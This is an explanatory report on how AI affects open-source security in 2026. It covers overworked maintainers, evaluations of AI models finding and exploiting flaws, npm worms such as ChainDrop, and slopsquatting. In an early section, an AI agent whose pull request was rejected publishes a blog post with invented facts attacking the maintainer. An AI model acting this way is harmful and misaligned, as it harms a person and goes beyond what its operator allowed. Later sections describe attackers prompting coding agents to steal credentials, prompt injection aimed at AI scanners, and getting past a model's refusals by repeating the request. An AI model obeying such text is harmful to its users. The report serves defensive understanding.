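AI can also exhaust maintainers through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. An unusual case in 2026 involved Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. It gets about 130 million downloads a month, according to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer quoted by jmason.ie (2026). The project requires a human to take responsibility for AI-written contributions.

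In February an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. The account belonged to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools and takes many steps with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The roughly 1,100-word post contained invented facts. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

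The agent's anonymous operator came forward after six days and described the project as a "social experiment". Shambaugh published the operator's explanation and the agent's instructions in a later post. The instructions described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included a directive not to stand down when it was right, but also one not to be an "asshole". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent asked how to handle comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

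Nobody can verify this account, because the operator is anonymous and has not published full activity logs. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an AI. His main evidence was the speed and volume of the agent's work during 59 hours of continuous activity. He also argued that whether the agent acted alone hardly matters to future victims, since personal attacks are now easy to produce, whoever orders them.

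The known facts do not support Techzine's description of the incident as part of an effort to exhaust maintainers until they accept malicious code. The proposed change was harmless, and the operator's stated aim was to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh also did not give in to the pressure.

### Do exhausted maintainers accept malicious code?

XZ's maintainer was exhausted and needed help, and the co-maintainer he took on planted the backdoor. The case shows that exhaustion can make a maintainer dependent on an untrustworthy colleague, but not that overwhelmed maintainers review code carelessly.

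Robinson told Techzine that since the XZ attack, his team had seen similar patterns on other projects, with attackers submitting harmful patches while fake accounts praised them in the comments. Techzine's article gives no project names or numbers and doesn't report whether any maintainer accepted such a patch. Robinson's observation suggests that attackers are copying the method, but it doesn't show that overwork makes the method succeed.

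Getting code into the overloaded projects described above mostly became harder. In October, curl cut the number of pull requests a contributor may have open at once to two. Its maintainers also do not look at a pull request until it has passed about 200 automated checks. The easiest thing for a tired maintainer to do with a stranger's code is to leave it in the queue, where a malicious change does no harm.

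Attackers could more plausibly compromise a project through suggested fixes for real vulnerabilities, since maintainers have good reason to rush them. The backwards finding from Anthropic's scanner was unintentional, and curl's maintainers noticed it. But it shows how a patch that looks like a security fix could introduce a vulnerability, and a maintainer with 44 other reports to read might well have missed the error.

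Overwork has more clearly made projects less secretive about flaws. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help with them. Stenberg called the change part of a "survival strategy" and conceded that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. The Linux kernel has gone further and now handles bugs found with AI through its public process, without an embargo, as *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reported on 1 December. The reasoning is that so many people find the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix.

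High-severity and critical flaws in curl are still reported privately. This only works if reporters recognise a serious flaw before they post it publicly, but Stenberg is not very worried about that because, in his experience, they almost never understate what they have found.

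## How good are AI models at finding and exploiting software flaws?

The reports that curl and Linux received in 2026 show that AI models can find many real flaws. Robinson assumed that the models were also getting better at exploiting flaws, a separate skill.

An attack through a new flaw takes up to four abilities. The attacker has to find a weakness in the code, prove that it is real, usually by making the program crash or misbehave, and write an exploit that turns the crash into something useful, such as running their own commands. Often they also have to move through a network from the first machine they reach to the one that holds what they want. Defenders need to find and prove flaws too. Exploits and intrusions mostly serve attackers, although professional testers use them to show how serious a flaw is.

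Someone can have one of these abilities and lack the next, as the researchers behind PHP2Shell did before they used AI.

### How a model searches for a flaw

Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can read the code first and decide what is worth trying.

Suppose a model were looking for Heartbleed in an old version of OpenSSL. It would read the heartbeat code and find that nothing compares a message's stated length with its real length. It would hypothesize that a false length makes the server send back extra memory. To test this, it would run OpenSSL on its own machine and send it a message with a false length. An overlong reply would confirm the flaw. If the reply were normal, the model would look elsewhere in the code for a check it had missed, revise its hypothesis and try again.

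An AI agent can repeat this loop for hours, and its operator can run many copies on different parts of the code. The test makes the results trustworthy, because a model that only reads code may report a flaw that another part of the program already prevents. Memory errors such as Heartbleed are fairly easy to test for, since special tools detect them reliably. Mistakes in a program's logic are harder to test for. If a program lets the wrong user read a file, nothing crashes, so the model needs information about what the program was supposed to allow.

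### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects, and the systems had to find and patch them without human help.

According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

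These totals combine seven systems, so no single one did as well. Planted flaws may be easier to find than mistakes that have survived years of review, though the systems also found 18 real flaws. The competition did not require exploits or intrusions. It showed that, by mid-2025, machines could find, prove and fix some flaws cheaply, all of which helps defenders.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Models were already good at finding flaws in early 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, a number equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

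In April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and released it only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But the company was more worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and join these into a complete attack.

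Anthropic tested exploitation separately by asking each model to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. Mozilla had since fixed the flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more attempts. These exploits attacked only the engine. To take over a user's computer, an attacker would normally also have to escape the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the machine.

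Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 5, the attacker fully controls what the program does next. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that Opus 4.6's best result was a single level 3 crash, while Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. That is a small share of the roughly 7,000 starting points in the test, but one such flaw in a widely used package could enable a very large attack.

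The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, tested Mythos independently. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The network was weakly defended, and AISI had built in a route for an attacker to find.

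### Was Mythos really a leap?

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the public evidence and reached one conclusion about exploiting flaws and another about finding them.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who thought the two models were equal had often seen results from an early version of Mythos, or from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

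The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of published high-severity and critical flaws was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Mythos arrived at the same time, but so did a great deal of funding, including up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as much. The security company AISLE said that even small downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

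curl was a useful test because other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. According to Epoch, Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability there and reported four others that were false. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools at finding flaws. One project cannot settle the matter, and there may simply have been little left to find. But something was left, as September's high-severity flaw showed.

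Epoch thought Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it could prove them and judge their severity. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check its own findings, which should reduce false alarms. That matters a great deal to maintainers, who would otherwise do the checking. Still, four out of five reports about curl were false, which is a poor rate even if the number of reports is small.

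### How fast are models improving?

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The length grows almost sixfold in a year at the faster rate, compared with almost threefold at the slower one. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the projections.

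OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several ways. The security company Irregular tests models against real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels imperfectly predict which challenges a model will fail. It still failed 61% of the hard challenges and all of the hardest ones. It scored 100% on the public test ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. ExploitBench gives models a description of a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so it does not test whether they can find one. But Gooding also reports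 that Astra found and exploited zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own.

### The UK's hardest test

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network belonging to a fictional company that did sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that nobody had planted a way in.

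*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a task in which the models began on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. Their goal was to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department's Windows systems, which would give them control of those systems. They received no guidance beyond this goal.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at the test, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A GPT-6.2 Astra run typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

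The models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations. The network took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive said he had expected it to hold for much longer.

| | The Last Ones, April | Zero Energy, December |
|---|---|---|
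| Route for the attacker | Planted | None planted |
| Security | Weak | Hardened |
| Human defenders | None | None |
| Best result | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs |

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms, whereas a real security team might notice an intruder who spends 15 hours experimenting on its network. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest security updates.

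A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test is therefore a better measure of what a model can do once it has some access than of how well it can break in. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. Real networks also often have neglected old machines and careless users, which would help an attacker.

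OpenAI classes both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its safety framework. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. AISI considered its own results consistent with the rating, though they bear mostly on the second criterion and involve a simulated target.

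The public uses these models with safeguards on. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can keep trying until a request gets through, although OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts and restricts them further.

### From patch to exploit

Attackers don't have to find new flaws. They can wait for a fix and work backwards from it.

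Anyone can compare an open-source project's code before and after a security fix, and the difference is often only a few lines. Heartbleed's fix, for example, added a check on a message's length, so an attacker could see that the old version would accept a false length. The attacker then has to work out how to reach those lines from outside and what to send. They can test an exploit by checking that it works on the old version and fails on the new one. With closed software, attackers usually have to compare the compiled programs, which is slower.

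AI models are well suited to writing exploits for flaws that have been fixed, because the fix shows where the flaw was and a model can check that its exploit works on the old version but not the new one. In April 2025, the security researcher Matthew Keeley used AI models to compare the old and new code of a remote-login program written in the language Erlang. He had a working exploit within hours, before anyone had published one. That August, the researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet described a system that wrote exploits for published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes, at about a dollar each. These researchers chose their own examples, and many flaws are harder to exploit, so the times are not averages.

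An attack's speed alone doesn't prove that the attackers used AI, because attackers could be fast without it, as they were with Heartbleed. The security company VulnCheck counted 159 flaws whose exploitation first became known in early 2025. For 28% of them, the evidence of exploitation appeared within a day of the flaw's publication. Some of these were zero-days, so the attackers had not used a fix to develop their exploits. In March 2026 another security company, Sysdig, saw attacks on Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours of a flaw's disclosure, although no exploit was public.

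AI may save attackers only hours on a famous flaw. It probably matters more for the many flaws that used to be too obscure to justify days of an expert's time. If an exploit costs a dollar, an attacker can afford to try building one from every fix a project publishes, including the hundreds in each new version of Linux. Operators have often put off minor updates because they assumed nobody would bother to attack the flaws those updates fix, which is now a much riskier assumption.

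### How far behind are downloadable models?

Companies can monitor how people use their models and ban attackers. They lose that control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Users can also remove these models' safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, it matched only a closed model from November 2025, but AISI had fewer of those tests and trusted them less.

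The downloadable models were also cheaper to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. It sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

If the gap stayed the same, downloadable models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warned against assuming this, because its comparison covers only older closed models, and Mythos was an unusually large advance. The gap still gives defenders a rough idea of how long they will have the best models before attackers can run something similar without supervision.

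### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Anthropic argues that AI could give defenders a lasting advantage. Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws first, and to write new software with fewer flaws. Developers know their own code, can search it before release and often get the strongest models early. Each fix protects everyone who installs the new version and leaves one fewer old flaw for attackers to find. Many defenders can search the same code in parallel, though maintainers then receive duplicate reports.

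This argument is weaker for open source than for closed software, because attackers can read the code too. Early access to models helps well-known projects most, since AI companies are more likely to invite them. A fix also protects only those who install it, and people still download vulnerable versions of Log4j.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, that AI favours attackers. Attackers can tell at once whether an exploit works, so they can leave an AI agent to keep trying, and they lose little when an attempt fails. Defenders work on systems that people are using, where a bad update can shut down the business just as an attack can, so someone has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

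Chismon's argument is strongest for installing fixes and responding to intruders. When defenders look for flaws in source code, they get nearly as clear feedback as attackers do, because they can test a private copy without disrupting anyone. The AI Cyber Challenge relied on this. AI can therefore speed up writing a fix much more easily than installing it in a hospital or a bank.

The common saying that attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all, exaggerates the attackers' advantage. The flaw has to be in software the victim runs and in a place the attacker can reach, and other protections may still stop the attack. But Zero Energy makes those protections look less reliable, at least when nobody is watching.

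Software makers issued record numbers of fixes over the summer as discoveries of flaws surged, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. British officials still had not seen one in early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), though the NCSC's head expected attacks to increase.

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) says in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers' tools included cheap downloadable models and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Both reports can be true because AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply without growing as fast as the number of newly discovered flaws.

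Defenders therefore seem to be ahead in finding flaws, at least in famous projects, while attackers benefit from the delay between a fix's release and its installation. Criminals could carry out an attack on the scale of Log4Shell using a flaw that a researcher had found and a maintainer had promptly fixed, if they had an exploit before most operators installed the update.

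## How do attackers plant malicious code in open source, and what does AI add?

An attacker can hide malicious code in an update to an existing package by stealing a maintainer's account or by winning the project's trust under a false identity. An attacker without access to an existing project can use slopsquatting, which means publishing a new package under a name that AI models tend to invent and waiting for people to install it.

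Most of the large supply-chain attacks of 2025 and 2026 relied on stolen accounts.

### How a worm spreads through npm

Developers' computers and build systems store tokens, which let programs log in to a service without a password. Anyone who steals an npm token may be able to publish new versions of every package its owner maintains. npm packages can also include scripts that run automatically during installation. An attacker can combine these two features into a worm, a program that spreads by itself:

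1. A developer or a build system installs an infected package, and npm runs its script.
2. The script searches the machine for tokens, keys and passwords and sends them to the attacker.
3. If it finds an npm token, it looks up which packages the token's owner can publish.
4. It downloads each of these packages, adds a copy of itself, raises the version number and publishes the result as an update.
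5. Other people install the updates, and the worm runs on their machines too.

The infected packages keep working and the installation finishes without errors, so most developers notice nothing.

The best-known worm of this kind is Shai-Hulud. According to Amazon Web Services, its first wave targeted 180 npm packages in September 2025, and a second wave followed in late November. Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, linked the second wave to the theft of about $8.5 million from its users.

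AI may have helped write the Shai-Hulud worm. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written one of the worm's scripts, which contained comments and emojis typical of AI-generated code. These are fairly weak evidence, because some people write scripts that way. The worm followed fixed instructions, so it didn't need a model to spread.

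The number of packages in an attack is a poor measure of its harm. In October and November 2025, AWS found about 150,000 malicious npm packages, far more than any worm had infected. Their purpose was to collect tea.xyz tokens, which are meant to reward open-source work.

### The Axios and LiteLLM compromises

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web. On 31 March 2026, attackers published two infected versions of it. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributes the attack to a financially motivated group known as Sapphire Sleet, among other names.

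The attackers tailored their deception to Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) quotes Saayman's account of how they posed as a company's founder, having copied both the founder's likeness and the company itself. They invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. The personal blog monkfrom.earth adds that the workspace had fake profiles of employees and other open-source maintainers, and that its channels linked to the company's LinkedIn posts. The attackers eventually gained access to Saayman's computer and used a stolen npm token to publish the infected versions.

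Those versions were available for about three hours, according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*, and gave the attackers remote access to machines that installed them. Techzine puts Axios's weekly downloads at over 300 million, while AWS says only that they exceed 100 million.

AI could have helped with nearly every part of this deception, but there is no direct evidence that it did. SC Media notes that the group has used generative AI to create false identities for job scams, and that OpenAI has acted against the group's accounts. Saayman wrote that the method resembled one in a Google report on the group's use of AI in social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). But copying a founder's likeness could mean anything from reusing a photograph to faking a video, and a patient scammer could have done the rest without AI.

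AWS attributes two earlier attacks to the same group with medium confidence. The first, in March 2025, put malicious code in a little-used package called typo-crypto, apparently as a rehearsal. The second, that September, compromised 18 popular packages, including debug and chalk. AWS cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the September attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

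In another campaign in March 2026, attackers known as TeamPCP targeted LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to many AI models. They also targeted Trivy, Telnyx and Checkmarx. Datadog Security Labs judged with reasonable confidence that this campaign was unrelated to the Axios attack. LiteLLM was probably attractive because programs that use it tend to hold keys to paid AI services. Targeting an AI tool does not show that TeamPCP used AI in the attack.

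### ChainDrop

A larger campaign began on 4 August. The headline of a Russian-language article, *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* (Antipov, 2026), calls it the year's largest attack on open source. The campaign started with keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data, after attackers took over the maintainer's account on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code.

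Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, reconstructs the attack for the security company StepSecurity. At 09:02 UTC, the attackers added a worm to keyv in what looked like an ordinary release. They also added a test that treated the new installation script as intended, and deleted the test 21 minutes later. At 09:35, they let keyv's own release system publish the package. The infected version therefore carried a valid certificate of origin, which the infected versions of Axios had lacked. The certificate correctly showed which code the system had built, but not whether the maintainer had approved it.

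The attackers infected 11 of the maintainer's packages this way, and by 13:20 the worm had spread to another 433. These belonged to at least a dozen unrelated organisations, including the food-delivery company Deliveroo and the software company Qlik. The worm often republished a package's older versions as well, so StepSecurity counted 2,212 infected versions. The count rose slightly as the investigation continued, and Integrity360, another security company, gives 452 packages and 2,251 versions.

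The government advisory *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (CSA Singapore, 2026) puts the packages' combined downloads at 2 billion a month. This is their normal traffic, not the number of infected copies. For example, keyv has about 154 million downloads a week. At that rate, it would have had about 1.5 million downloads in the 100 minutes before npm withdrew the infected version, and some of those would have been of older, clean versions.

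Investigators confirmed far fewer infections than that. StepSecurity searched about 44,000 public build runs for connections to the attackers' server. Apart from five of its own tests, it found ten, all from Backstage, an open-source project for building developer portals. The worm had run there, but StepSecurity found no evidence that it stole credentials. The affected jobs held only a temporary token that expired when they finished.

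Unit 42 saw the worm run in 10 separate environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories, in five accounts, that matched the worm's method of storing stolen data. Each company sees only part of the internet, so the real number of victims is probably much higher. After the attackers moved to a new server on the evening of 4 August, Unit 42 saw connections to it from four continents within about 19 hours.

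The attackers had planned for that move by having the worm look up its server's address on the Ethereum blockchain, so they could change the address without updating any infected machine. They had registered the original addresses on 22 May, more than ten weeks before the attack. The worm could also post stolen GitHub tokens, lightly encoded, in the public descriptions of code changes, where other copies of the worm would search for and use them.

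Unit 42 found a quieter routine in the worm for one project, the JavaScript library of the search engine OpenSearch. The worm would have published a version of the library with one extra dependency, whose name looked like part of the project, without stealing anything. Unit 42 did not see this routine run.

The operators' identity is unknown. The worm shut itself down on computers set to Russian, which Likhith takes as a sign that the operators speak Russian. Russian-speaking criminals often do this, but anyone can copy it.

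### Did AI make the worms worse?

Microsoft's analysis of ChainDrop reports no use of AI by the attackers. They may have used a model to write the code without leaving any trace, but the worm spread by following fixed instructions.

In Sonatype's *The Great Shift*, a set of predictions for 2026, researcher Garrett Calpouzos expected more worms that infect developers and republish their packages. ChainDrop did this. He also suggested that future worms might use AI tools on the victim's machine to adapt themselves to each package, which would make them harder to detect. AWS warns that attackers can use AI to make every copy of their malware different, so that scanners have no fixed pattern to look for. ChainDrop's main file was identical in every infected package, so it used neither technique.

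Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that security expert Katie Paxton-Fear described ChainDrop's method as nothing new after Shai-Hulud. The attack moved quickly because it was automated, and this kind of automation does not require AI.

AI may matter more for packages that attackers write from scratch. Many malicious packages used to be recognizable by their broken language, thin documentation or obviously copied code. AWS says that attackers can now use AI to generate thousands of lines of tidy code around a backdoor, with convincing documentation and a plausible history of changes. It has also seen attackers split malicious code among several packages that each look harmless, although a skilled programmer could do that without AI.

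Worm attacks continued after August. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known Shai-Hulud payload reappeared in four npm releases in September after a gap of 111 days. Later that month, another worm infected npm and PyPI at the same time. According to *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), it activated when someone ran the infected code, not during installation, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it. By 21 October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) could reasonably describe such attacks as ordinary.

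### False contributors

The XZ attacker won the maintainer's trust rather than stealing an account. Robinson says his team has since seen fake accounts endorsing harmful patches, which is plausible but hard to check without the projects' names. Techzine argues that language models have made fake contributors much easier to create, while checking whether a contributor is genuine takes at least as much effort as before.

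The best-documented similar case is from April 2024, a few weeks after the XZ backdoor was discovered. OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, published a joint alert about a suspicious series of emails. The senders used different names but overlapping email addresses. They urged OpenJS to update one of its popular projects to fix critical vulnerabilities, without describing any, and wanted to become its maintainers despite having done little work on it. OpenJS gave none of them access. It also noticed a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation.

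That was an attempt to take over a project rather than to submit a harmful patch backed by a group of fake supporters, and the alert did not name the projects. No publicly documented case since XZ seems to match Robinson's description closely. He could still be right, because a maintainer who turns away a suspicious stranger may never write about it, and people don't report fake contributors they don't yet suspect.

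Such an attack can also take years. In the XZ case, Jia Tan contributed for 28 months before adding the backdoor. An attacker who started copying the XZ attack in April 2024, on the same timetable, would not have been ready until August 2026.

AWS says it has observed attackers slowly building trust in this way. They publish a useful package, then fix bugs and add features for weeks or months while other projects come to depend on it. Sometimes they try to become contributors to an existing project instead. AWS compares XZ to the debug, chalk and Axios attacks, where the attackers also worked to look trustworthy. The comparison is rather loose, though, because those attackers tricked people who already had access, whereas Jia Tan earned access by contributing to XZ.

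AI could help a false contributor most by writing the code that earns maintainers' trust. Inventing a name and writing a few angry emails was always easy, but Jia Tan also had to supply competent code all that time. An AI agent could now do much of that work for many projects at once. Maintainers might respond by giving less weight to good patches from strangers, which would also make it harder for honest newcomers to gain their trust.

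When ChainDrop added itself to a victim's projects on GitHub, it signed the changes "claude", as if an AI assistant had made them. Developers who are used to an assistant making small changes to their code may not check these changes closely.

### Slopsquatting

The word "slopsquatting" combines "slop" with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering a misspelled version of a popular package's name to catch developers who mistype it. (Techzine prints the word as "slot squatting", probably a mishearing.) In slopsquatting, the attacker registers a plausible package name that an AI model makes up when writing code, and developers who follow the model's advice install the attacker's code.

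In the founding study, *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for downloadable models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

An attacker also needs to know in advance which names a model will invent. To test whether the names are predictable, the researchers took prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name came back all ten times. An attacker could therefore collect names by asking a model common programming questions and noting which recommended packages do not exist.

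These tests used models that are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Sonatype's 2026 report has a newer and higher figure, 27.76%, but that is the share of a model's recommended dependency upgrades that pointed to a version that did not exist. This is weak evidence about slopsquatting, because an invented version of a real package normally makes the installation fail, and an attacker could not publish that version without first gaining control of the package. Sonatype also has a commercial interest in showing that AI models choose dependencies badly.

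It is unclear whether slopsquatting has had any real victims. In an early demonstration, security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under a name that kept appearing in models' suggestions, and it received thousands of downloads. This suggests the method can work, though automated systems may have made some of the downloads. Techzine writes that attackers now register invented names, and AWS calls slopsquatting an emerging technique, but neither names a malicious package or a victim.

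A slopsquatted package would also be unlikely to reach as many machines as ChainDrop. The package would spread only to people whose model suggests the invented name, whereas keyv reaches millions of machines as a dependency of other packages. But one victim might be enough if that person could publish a popular package, because a worm could use their token to spread further.

### Coding agents as a target

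A coding agent is an AI program that writes and runs code, often on a developer's own computer. It can install packages and run commands, and it may have access to the same tokens as the developer. Many people don't approve each step their agents take, which makes the agents useful to an attacker.

The clearest use of AI in any of these supply-chain attacks involved AI tools on the victims' machines. In late August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a popular npm package, and added code that sent prompts to AI command-line tools to steal sensitive files. AWS noticed the unusual prompts and began an emergency response within 30 minutes. Based on its own investigation, AWS says the attackers failed to generate valid access tokens and so obtained no data, but this does not rule out thefts from other people who installed Nx. AWS later changed the instructions of its assistant, Amazon Q, so that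 it would refuse to collect credentials.

The Nx attackers intended a model to do some of the searching that Shai-Hulud did with fixed code. A model is more flexible because it can recognise a password in a file that no programmer thought to list, but it is less reliable because it may refuse. ChainDrop used a list of about 140 places to look.

That list included the login files of Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and several other AI tools. An attacker with a stolen login can use a model at the victim's expense. The attacker is also harder to identify, because the AI company sees the activity under the victim's name and may ban the victim instead.

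ChainDrop also tried to spread through the settings of developers' tools. It added files to a victim's projects so that it would run again when someone opened the project in the code editor VS Code or started a session with the coding agent Claude Code. The developer would not have to install a package. Likhith describes both triggers as working, but Unit 42 found that in the version it examined, the Claude Code trigger pointed to the wrong folder for the worm's main file, so only the VS Code trigger could start the worm. This mistake would be easy to correct in a later version.

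Attackers can plant malicious code through VS Code extensions without using AI. In May 2026, GitHub confirmed that an employee had installed a malicious extension. SiliconANGLE's *How to combat the new threats in open-source libraries* (2026), a guest article, says the breach gave attackers access to around 4,000 of GitHub's internal code repositories. It also says attackers now use AI to attack many targets at once, but gives no evidence that they did so in this case.

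Companies also use AI models to check packages for malicious code, and AWS expects attackers to try to deceive these models. A package could contain hidden instructions, perhaps in a comment or a test file, to skip a file or report that everything is safe. This is called prompt injection. AWS gives no example of a malicious package that has fooled a scanner this way.

Agents could also increase the danger by installing new packages more often. Backstage kept a lockfile, a list of the exact dependency versions it had chosen, which should have protected it from ChainDrop. But some of its tests built a new application from scratch and fetched the latest version of every dependency, including an infected package. A coding agent starting a new project may well do the same, unless its user has told it to avoid versions only a few hours old.

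## What was PHP2Shell, and how was it found and fixed?

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP that let outsiders run their own commands on web servers. Like Heartbleed and Log4Shell, they were mistakes rather than planted code. In August 2026, researchers using AI models worked out how to exploit them, and PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October.

People use PHP mainly to write websites. When a visitor requests a page, the web server passes the request to PHP, which runs the site's code, fetches any data it needs from a database and produces the page. WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and the software behind Wikipedia work this way. The flaws were in PHP itself, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes.

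### What "70% of websites" counts

News reports often said that PHP runs about 70% of websites. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) links this figure to W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites. W3Techs counts only sites whose server-side language it can identify, and it counts a neglected blog the same as Wikipedia, so the figure doesn't measure PHP's share of the web's traffic or machines.

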